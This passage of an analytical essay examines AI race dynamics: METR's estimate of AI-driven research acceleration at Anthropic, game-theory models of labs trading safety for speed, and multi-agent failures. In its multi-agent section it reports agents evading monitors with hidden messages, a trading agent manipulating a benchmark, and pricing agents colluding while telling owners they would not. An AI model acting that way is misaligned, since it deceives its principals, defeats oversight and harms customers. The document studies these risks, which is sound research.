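The main reason to expect a runaway lead is that a better model may help its maker build the next one faster. The best outside evidence covers only one company, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sent staff there for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

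Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or because other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

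Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic said publicly in August that its research was speeding up "but not yet by a factor of 2", while in its private report it put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher.

Between June and mid-November, Anthropic's best public score rose by 13 points and OpenAI's by about 14. Revisions to the index may account for a few of those points, but in five months both companies gained nearly a year's worth of progress at the old rate of 14 points a year. The same cause seems to have sped up both. If only Anthropic had sped up, to 28 points a year, it would have pulled 7 points ahead in six months of a rival that started level and stayed at 14.

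Google's progress is harder to interpret. Mantell and Stewart report that Gemini 4 Argon scored 9 points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash had in early September. At the old rate, a 9-point gain would take nearly eight months. But Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper line, so part of the jump may come from comparing a small model with a large one. The scores also don't measure how much AI helped with the research. An outside assessment like METR's would help.

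The AI Futures Project took METR's estimate very seriously. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the speed-up due to AI at 1.7-fold. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is an AI so good at research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Even if the recent trend continues in a straight line, without further acceleration, AI would reach that level by the end of 2027.

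The same forecasters have changed their minds a lot in a year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, which they later raised to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. They now think AI is five months ahead of the scenario, and the biggest single reason is the heavily redacted METR report. They might well be right this time, but their model predicted the present so poorly that it isn't a very reliable guide to next year.

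Observers also disagree about what is left to automate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the newsletter Latent Space reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, saw it as the automated research intern he had wanted. But when Epoch gave leading models eleven tasks from its own work, they were weakest at skills such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong repeated the test with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An AI that runs experiments but can't choose them well would speed up research until human judgement became the bottleneck.

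### How followers catch up

If better algorithms matter more than chips, a lead depends heavily on keeping secrets. Anthropic evidently thinks so, since it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Such information can get out when researchers publish papers or change employers. A rival can also query a model and train its own on the answers, which is called distillation. Spies can steal the training method or the model itself. Lifland and colleagues expect that if a US company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the weights too.

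Followers also benefit from falling costs. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that costs $600 million in computing power to train today would cost $100 million in a year and about $17 million in two. A follower with a sixth of the leader's budget could match the leader's current model in a year, if it learns of the improvements.

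A simple model shows how these forces compete. Let G be the leader's lead in points. Suppose each point of lead helps the leader gain another b points a year on its rival, because better AI speeds up its research. Suppose leaks and imitation also take away k points a year for each point of lead. Then

dG/dt = (b − k) × G

If b is 3 and k is 2, a lead of 5 points grows to about 14 in a year. If b is only 1, it shrinks to about 2. The unipolar and multipolar views differ on whether b is larger than k for long enough to matter. The close race between Anthropic and OpenAI suggests that k has been at least as large as b so far. This could change if labs became much more secretive, or if they stopped releasing their best models, which would leave rivals nothing to distil.

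### Why four months could be a long lead

A lead can stay the same length in months and still become far larger in capability. Suppose a follower always reaches the leader's level exactly four months later:

| Pace of progress | Points gained per year | Size of a four-month lead | Equivalent at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old pace** | 14 | About 5 points | 4 months |
| **Twice as fast** | 28 | About 9 points | 8 months |
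| **Ten times as fast** | 140 | About 47 points | 40 months |

If AI progress became ten times faster and the follower still took four months to catch up, the leader's AI would be more than three years ahead, measured at today's pace. To keep the gap at 5 points, the follower would have to catch up in about two weeks. It might manage that by stealing the model, but probably not by hiring away researchers or reading papers.

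The large gap would last only as long as progress stayed fast. If the leader ran into a limit, such as a shortage of chips, the follower would arrive at the same limit four months later and the gap would close. The lead matters if the leader could do something irreversible before then. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, an attack would have to take less time than the lag plus the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. Four months might be plenty of time to attack computer networks, but it is very little time to build an army of robots, however clever the designer.

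### What would settle it

Epoch's public scores can't show whether a lab has a much better model that it hasn't released. To find out, a trusted tester would need to score every leading lab's internal models soon after training. The labs could keep the results private, and the tester could report only the gap between first and second place. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that companies will sometimes allow this kind of access. But a rival would have less reason to trust the result if the leader could redact most of the evidence.

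Estimating b would take assessments like METR's at several labs, repeated every few months with the same method. If the leader's research speeds up more than its closest rival's, the lead should become self-reinforcing. Another useful measurement would be how much of the speed-up remains when a team gets better AI but no extra chips. Estimating k would mean recording when one lab discovers an important method and when each of the others starts using it. Both dates are trade secrets, so this too would need a tester with access to several labs.

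Researchers couldn't tell from either number how many points of lead are enough to overpower a rival. They could test part of this directly by having the newest model attack a simulated network defended by a model from four months earlier. If the older model usually holds out, a four-month lead gives little advantage in cyberwarfare. If it starts losing as progress speeds up, the lead is becoming dangerous even though it is still four months.

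## Does competition make AI development more dangerous?

By late 2026 the leading developers were closely matched. People who worry about AI often assume that a close race is dangerous, and economists and philosophers have built models to work out when it is. In the prisoner's dilemma between two labs, the higher payoff for going fast was just a premise. These models derive the payoffs from the size of a lab's lead, the number of its rivals and the damage a disaster would do. In most of them, competition makes developers less careful than they would all like to be, but the models differ on what would help.

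### A lead lets a team be careful

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, which they published as a journal article in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

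Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's safety level depends on what the follower would do:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ.
2. Overtaking would be worth about s − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of winning safely.
3. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e).
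4. The follower therefore stays behind if s − Δ is no more than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ / e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the level rises to 0.4. The follower could still win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to do so.

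A longer lead or less enmity between competitors makes the winner safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) suggests that firms might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first may not be much of an advantage, or because the disaster may threaten an economy they all depend on. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

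Taken literally, the formula means that two teams with equal capabilities take no precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in November 2026, and both still test their models, so the formula exaggerates. It leaves out customers and regulators, and it assumes each team makes a single decision about safety for the whole race. It is more useful for showing the direction of the effect, which is that a precaution reduces a team's chance of winning more when its rival is closer.

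### When knowing more raises the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know different amounts. Suppose enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody's capability, not even its own** | 0% | 60% |
| **Only its own capability** | 33% | 67% |
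| **Everyone's capability** | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about its position in the race gains little by taking risks. With two teams, cutting safety by 0.1 raises a team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But it also adds 10 points to the risk of disaster whenever that team wins, which is half the time, so the gain and the loss cancel out. A team that knows it is only slightly behind is much more tempted to cut safety, because a small cut guarantees that it wins.

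There are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams can also be slightly safer when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

The result complicates the case for more openness between labs, because public benchmark scores give labs this sort of information. But it depends on the assumption that each team chooses its level of safety once and never sees what the others chose.

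### More firms, more speed

In Armstrong's model, each team's capability is random. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead choose how to divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed.

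Competition could make AI development more or less dangerous, because an extra rival has two opposite effects. In *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (2026, seminar version), Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita explain that each firm in a larger field has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, which weakens its reason to race. But a firm suffers the consequences of its own recklessness only if it wins, and its chance of winning falls from a half with one equal rival to a tenth with nine. In their model, the second effect outweighs the first, so with more rivals AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

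Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, a catastrophe costs every firm 150, and the chance of catastrophe is 50% whoever wins. Building AGI is then worth

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25

If nobody built AGI, every firm would get a payoff of zero. But a firm that stays out while a rival builds it can expect −75, so the firm is better off trying to build AGI first.

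Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that firms in this position may as well take part, since a catastrophe would affect them anyway. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds every firm would relieve the pressure on each of them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rivals supported the idea. Critics suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of companies already in the lead. Executives could be motivated by both safety and profit, and the model gives no way to tell which matters more.

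Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make AGI safer when there are few competitors, because firms then have enough to work on both safety and capabilities. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the effect reverses at the same number of firms where AGI stops being worth having. Limiting computing power might therefore help when many firms compete but do harm when only two do. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious government project could also help if private firms respond by slowing down.

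### A disaster that everyone shares

It seems natural that a big enough disaster would frighten everyone into stopping. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might not. Suppose two players can each deploy AGI, and the winner takes everything. Let V be the value of winning, p the chance that the AGI is safe, D the damage to each player if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. Deploying first is worth

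p × V − (1 − p) × D − I

while letting the rival deploy first is worth

−(1 − p) × D

The expected damage is in both expressions, so it cancels out when a player compares them. So deploying first is better whenever p × V > I, however large D is.

If p is 50% and I is 10, both players will rush to deploy once the prize is worth more than 20. If the damage is 100, deploying is better than having no AGI only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". If the damage is 1,000, the region stretches from 20 to 1,020. A nuclear standoff is different because a country that doesn't attack avoids the war, so greater destruction gives it a stronger reason to wait.

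A player's confidence in its own safety work makes this worse. Suppose a lab thinks its AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. If the damage from an unsafe AGI is 100, letting the rival go first raises the expected damage to the lab by 20. That is more than the 10 it costs to deploy, so the lab would race even if the prize were worthless. Plan C relies on much the same reasoning.

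Tan suggests making the firm that deploys unsafe AGI liable for the damage, or making the winner share the prize. In the example with damage of 100, the suicide region disappears if the loser gets about 45% of the prize. Liability is harder to arrange, since nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe. Tan thinks liability could still deter firms beforehand, partly because the same failures can cause smaller disasters.

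The damage cancels out only if the rival is about to deploy anyway and its AGI would be equally dangerous. If the rival would wait in response, the first player can avoid the disaster by waiting, so the size of the disaster matters again. Tan applies the model to the last stage of a race that has already started and cites other work in which cooperation is easier when players can still choose whether to race.

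### How much faster do racing labs go?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the problem using numbers from a scenario. Three labs go through a takeoff, from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A fixed 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers.

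Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In the model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. But a slower lab also spends longer at each level, and keeping a dangerous AI system in use is itself a risk.

Gan asks how much an extra month of delay has to reduce the danger before it is worth the wait. If the labs decide together, it has to cut the cumulative hazard by only 0.25 percentage points, which is the cost of getting their money a month later. A lab that decides alone requires

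N × r + k × (N − 1) × w

where N is the number of labs, r is the 0.25% monthly cost of waiting, w is the prize for commercial leadership as a share of everything at stake, and k measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning it. In Gan's baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, which makes k about 0.075, and w is one half.

The N × r part comes to 0.75%. A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each considers only its own losses, so it counts a third of the harm from its speed. The contest for the prize adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. With both parts included, a racing lab requires 33 times as much safety from each month of delay as the three labs would if they acted together.

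| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three labs race** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but still competes for the prize** | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| **Speed doesn't affect who wins the prize** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **One rule for every lab** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Even a research share of 0.06% allows substantial research late in the model, because computing power doubles every six months. After 69 months there is about 2,900 times as much, and 0.06% of that is more than three times what a racing lab uses for research at the start. If a common rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the best such rule would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

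A common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 69 percentage points, but how much of that comes from removing the contest between labs depends on which cause is addressed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance by 63 points, or 91% of the total reduction. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the reduction. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger finds the prize three times as tempting. Gan averages the two shares to get 65%.

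Rules that cover only safety work do much less. If every lab has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety, the racing labs raise their research share to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Adding a common rule on research to the same safety spending lowers it to 4.1%. Gan therefore doubts that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, will slow the race. Restraint by a single lab also achieves little. If one lab adopts the 0.06% share alone, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

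The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and none of the figures here is a forecast. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that labs really race this hard, or that they do so because of the prize.

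These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If a full-speed takeoff has only a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, a common rule lowers that to 3.8%, and the contest's average share of the blame falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, the labs would spend more than half their computing power on research even without a contest. The model also leaves out what customers lose by waiting four more years for better AI, and what people outside the labs would lose in a catastrophe.

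### When two firms can slow down together

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) looks for conditions under which firms would slow down without anyone enforcing it.

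The model has two firms, each of which can develop AI at any speed from a complete pause to full speed and can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of full speed. AI is dangerous only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate a with its own capability and shrink at a smaller rate b with its rival's.

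Whether the firms slow down depends on how dangerous it is to race. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as a single rate of disaster, which they compare with two thresholds:

lower threshold = (1 − g) × (a − b)

upper threshold = (1 − g) × a

Below the lower threshold, racing is worth the risk even if both firms do it, so neither would stick to an agreement to go slower. Above the upper threshold, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between the two, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race and also for both to keep pace with safety, as in the stag hunt. A firm loses *a* in growth if it slows down alone, but only *a* − *b* if its rival slows down too.

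If a is 2, b is 1 and safety research advances at half of full speed, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At 90% of full speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to make the firms cooperate. Technical safety work therefore helps with the political problem, because firms that wait for it give up less. But the firms have to slow down early enough. If safety research has fallen too far behind, the leader will keep racing, because waiting for it to catch up would take too long and be dangerous in itself.

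Greater danger makes restraint easier in this model, the opposite of what Tan found. A firm that slows down can expect its rival to notice and respond, and neither has to make a final decision to deploy. Which model fits better may depend on the stage of the race. Labs that release a new AI system every few months have many chances to respond to each other, but they would have far fewer if one were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

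Secrecy makes it harder for firms to slow down together. Suppose firms can see each other's models only when they are released, six months after training. If firms advance at half of full speed while doing safety research, a firm that secretly races can gain three months of full-speed progress on its rival before the rival finds out. When the danger is between the thresholds, this delay can be long enough to make cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on models before their release.

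This is compatible with Armstrong's result about information because the two models concern different kinds. A team in Armstrong's model learns how close its rival is and can't respond to what the rival does, while a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's learns whether its rival has slowed down and can respond if it hasn't. A lab could therefore let inspectors confirm that it was keeping to an agreed pace without publishing how close it was to its next breakthrough.

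Even this kind of openness can backfire. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), once a firm stops it can't start again, and its rival notices only after a random delay. If the delay is long, both firms may race until disaster is certain. A shorter delay helps, but it also means each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. When the firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Much faster detection restores it. If the firms trust each other very little, meaning each thinks its rival may keep going no matter what, they always race to disaster.

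### Fewer labs or more open ones?

The models suggest two very different policies. One is to have fewer labs. In Gan's baseline, two racing labs have a 53% chance of catastrophe, three have 75%, and four or five have 81%. A single lab would have no competitors and would go as slowly as labs under a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find that consolidation can help, and Armstrong and his co-authors recommend mergers in most situations.

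The effect of a merger depends on which labs merge, though. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. If the top two merge and are together as capable as the better one, the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3, and in Armstrong's model the winner can be more careful. If the two followers merge and become more capable than either was alone, the lead shrinks.

Gan proposes the opposite policy as an ideal, in which all the labs remain but each publishes its capability research immediately. They would then advance together, so no lab could win the prize by being faster. Sharing would also remove the other cause of racing. When labs work separately, one that speeds up gets the whole benefit of arriving sooner but counts only a third of the danger it adds. When they share everything, one lab's research moves all three forward a little and adds to a danger they all share, so that lab's gains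 and risks are in the same proportion as the industry's. The labs would therefore slow voluntarily to the pace of the common rule.

In Armstrong's model, the same policy could be disastrous. If publishing made all the teams equally capable, no team would have a lead, and the winner would take no safety precautions. The models differ because in Gan's, nothing can put a lab ahead once the research is public, while in Armstrong's, a lab can still get ahead by cutting its precautions.

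Real labs would be somewhere between these two cases, probably closer to Armstrong's. Two labs with identical research would still decide separately how long to test their models before release, and the one that tested less could be first to market. Gan admits that labs would publish late and keep some findings to themselves, and that foreign rivals would read the rest. Gan's model also covers only catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, so it leaves out people who might use the published research to do harm.

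The models also leave out some costs of consolidation. All of them count a safe victory as a success whoever wins, so they can't be used to weigh a lower risk of accidents against the greater risk of a coup by whoever controls the last remaining lab. Merging American labs also wouldn't remove a Chinese competitor. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita note that countries have an extra reason to race, which is to stop a rival from winning.

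### Safety work in practice

In all the models, safety work slows a developer down. A long series of tests before release does this, but other safety work makes the product better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the two kinds of safety work are hard to separate, and argues that fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident. For example, a company whose coding agent deletes its customers' files will lose those customers to a competitor.

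The same article argues that developers neglect research on rare catastrophes, citing a growing number of stories about leading companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. This fits the multitask model, since customers can't see how thorough those tests were. The article also says that key decision-makers seem to believe that whoever wins the race to AGI will decide humanity's future. If so, the very large prizes in the race models may at least match what the racers think they are competing for.

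Other industries offer clearer cases of competition eroding safety. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how Boeing hurried to release the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus. Inadequate testing and pilot training led to two crashes within months that killed 346 people. The paper's example of the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal fits less well. The company had cut spending on maintenance and training because profits were falling, and a firm can do that without being in a race.

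People remember the cases where competition ended in disaster, but airlines compete fiercely and flying is still very safe. Investigators study each crash, regulators can ground an aircraft, and passengers hear about it when they do. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators worldwide grounded the plane, which cost Boeing billions of dollars. Competition can reward safety when failures are visible and the company responsible pays for them. An AI developer can't learn from a long record of catastrophes as aviation has, and it might not survive the first one.

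Competition does less to prevent harm that customers don't notice or that falls on other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of recommendation algorithms, which spread addictive content despite healthy competition between the companies that used them. Those companies competed for attention, so a rival gained little by offering something less addictive.

The direct evidence from AI labs is weaker. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race was starting that day. This shows that Microsoft felt it was in a race, but not that it cut any particular test. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI, in May 2024, and Tan treats this as a sign that labs trade safety for speed. But the team's two leaders had just resigned, and closing one team doesn't show how much the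 company spent on safety overall or whether it would have spent more without competitors.

Better evidence would come from the labs' own records of how long they tested each model and how much computing power they used for safety. If Armstrong's model is roughly right, testing times should shrink when a rival gets close. If Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are right, the share of resources that goes to safety should fall when new competitors enter. Even a clear pattern could have another explanation, such as labs testing faster because they have automated the tests. The most useful cases would be surprise releases, where a lab learned that a rival was ahead after it had planned its testing. If the lab shortened its tests that week, competition would be the likely reason.

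## Do individually well-behaved AI agents behave well together?

Even careful labs mostly test their models one at a time. After release, thousands of companies and individuals run the same model as an agent, and those agents deal with agents that work for other people. The production web and the ten agents at the reservoir were thought experiments about how these interactions could go wrong. Researchers have since put language models in charge of simulated shops, fisheries and marketplaces, and some groups of models have failed in ways that testing a single model would have missed.

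Much of this work belongs to cooperative AI, a research programme that Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out in 2020. It studies how to build AI systems that help people, AI agents or a mix of the two cooperate. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond, Chan and colleagues widened the subject to include cooperation that others don't want, such as price-fixing. They also argue that aligning each agent with its own principal won't prevent conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

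### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and what people need from them. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. In conflict, agents with partly different goals end up with a result when another possible result would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when people rely on them to compete.

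Hammond and colleagues illustrate miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5. One had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance, and the other had learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated encounters, while models without this training failed only twice. An example of conflict is a group of agents that overfish a shared lake. For collusion, they point to German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with competition.

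Miscoordination is expected to fade as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. But conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing interests that differ from everyone else's.

Miscoordination is still a problem. Anthropic let swarms of agents work together on computer games for 12 hours at a time. As the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, the share of code changes that made it into the shared program fell, steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4. Assigning the agents to teams or making one of them chief executive made little difference to the games, which were bad in every version. All the agents worked for the same principal, so rivalry between principals can't explain the result.

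Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors, any of which can contribute to several kinds of failure:

| Risk factor | How it can cause trouble |
|---|---|
| **Information asymmetries** | An agent gains by hiding what it knows. One trading agent, trained only to make a profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark |
| **Network effects** | Errors grow as they pass between agents. After GPT-3.5 had rewritten news articles eight times, its score on questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% |
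| **Selection pressures** | Users keep whichever agents perform best, even if they do it by deceiving others |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Agents react to each other in a loop. In 2011 two pricing bots on Amazon ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
| **Commitment and trust** | Agents can't make promises that others believe, or they make threats that they can't take back |
| **Emergent agency** | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has |
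| **Multi-agent security** | Agents evade their monitors together. GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time |

Some of these failures come from flaws in a model, and others come from the situation the agents are in. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether improving one agent, while the others stay the same, would benefit its principal. If it would, the developer has a strong incentive to train the flaw away. If it would leave the principal worse off, aligning the agent more closely with that principal won't help, and somebody has to change the conditions under which the agents interact.

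### High prices without an agreement

Economists already knew that simple learning algorithms could keep prices high together, but those algorithms first needed long and costly training, which language models don't need. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, last updated August 2026) put two language models in charge of competing firms for 300 periods.

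In each period, each agent sets a price, then sees the other's price and its own sales and profit. The agents can't communicate, they don't know how sales depend on price, and nobody tells them that the rival is a machine. Their instructions make the user's long-run profit the top priority and include nothing about collusion.

Each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that charges p₁ while its rival charges p₂ sells

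q = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

If both firms think only about the current period, they charge 1.47 and earn about 22.3 each. A monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92 and earn about 33.8 from each. If both firms charged 1.92, either could earn about 41 for one period by dropping to 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.92. But if the rival then cut its own price and both settled at 1.47, the firm would earn 11.5 less in every later period than if both had stayed at 1.92. An agent that cares about long-run profit and expects its rival to respond this way therefore has good reason not to undercut.

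In the original experiments, GPT-4 agents with an extra reminder about profitability earned close to the monopoly profit. Other agents, whose instructions mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, charged less, but their average price of 1.69 was still well above 1.47. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the reminder about profitability. The behaviour persisted after two years of progress in AI, with an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.2 over the last 50 periods.

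The agents' written plans show part of the reason. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a warning against price wars and let the agent set its price again. The new price was substantially higher, whereas inserting a plan to undercut the rival lowered the price.

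Both agents are serving their owners, but neither acts for the customers, who pay the high prices. An agent that always charged 1.47 would earn its owner only about 22 once the rival had matched it, so aligning the agents more closely with their owners could leave customers worse off. A developer could train its model to put competition above the user's profit, but shop owners might then switch to a model that didn't.

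Some owners would be alarmed to learn that they were helping to fix prices, but they might not find out by asking their agents. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it would not. It may also be unclear whether anyone has broken the law, since competition law developed around agreements between people, and these agents make no agreement.

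High prices are not completely stable, though. When an agent with the profitability reminder faced one with the hint about lower prices, both charged more than the competitive price, but the one with the hint earned more. Owners who compare results may therefore choose agents that price more aggressively, which would benefit customers. The experiment is also much simpler than most markets, with two firms, constant costs, and no newcomers to undercut them both.

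### Fishing the same lake

Collusion between agents harms outsiders, but ruining a shared resource also harms the agents' own principals. GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, tested 15 language models on fishing in a shared lake, grazing animals on a common pasture and limiting industrial pollution. Hammond and colleagues report that even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

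A little overfishing by one agent can empty a shared lake. Suppose five agents fish a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month. If each takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake fills up again, so they can keep fishing indefinitely. If one agent takes 20 instead, only 40 tons remain, which grow to 80. After another month of the same, 20 tons remain and grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, and the fish are gone. In practice this can happen faster, because agents often respond to overfishing by taking more themselves.

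Some of this may be bad planning. An agent that emptied the lake even when alone would be failing its own principal, and ordinary training could fix that. So running this kind of experiment with one agent is a good control. If agents manage the lake well alone but empty it together, the problem lies in their incentives.

The 54% figure comes from 2024 models, and stronger models may well plan better. Better planning should help here because the agents meet every month, and those that hold back can respond if others don't. It would help much less at the reservoir, where each agent gains by taking more water whatever the others do.

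How well agents cooperate seems to depend on their character as well as their skill. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which agents repeatedly faced a social dilemma, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini agents often cooperated less than 60% of the time. The models had similar capabilities at the start, so their developers' training choices may explain the difference. But each group contained only one kind of model, and a cooperative agent might do badly among less cooperative ones.

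### Shopping agents that take the first offer

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 agents shop for customers and 300 sell for businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want empanadas and a place with free parking. The shopping agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one. Its success is

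utility = value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the order meets all the customer's requirements and 0 if it misses any. The value is twice the average price of the items. If they cost $20 on average, a suitable meal for $18 is worth 40 − 18 = $22 to the customer, while an unsuitable one for $15 is worth −$15.

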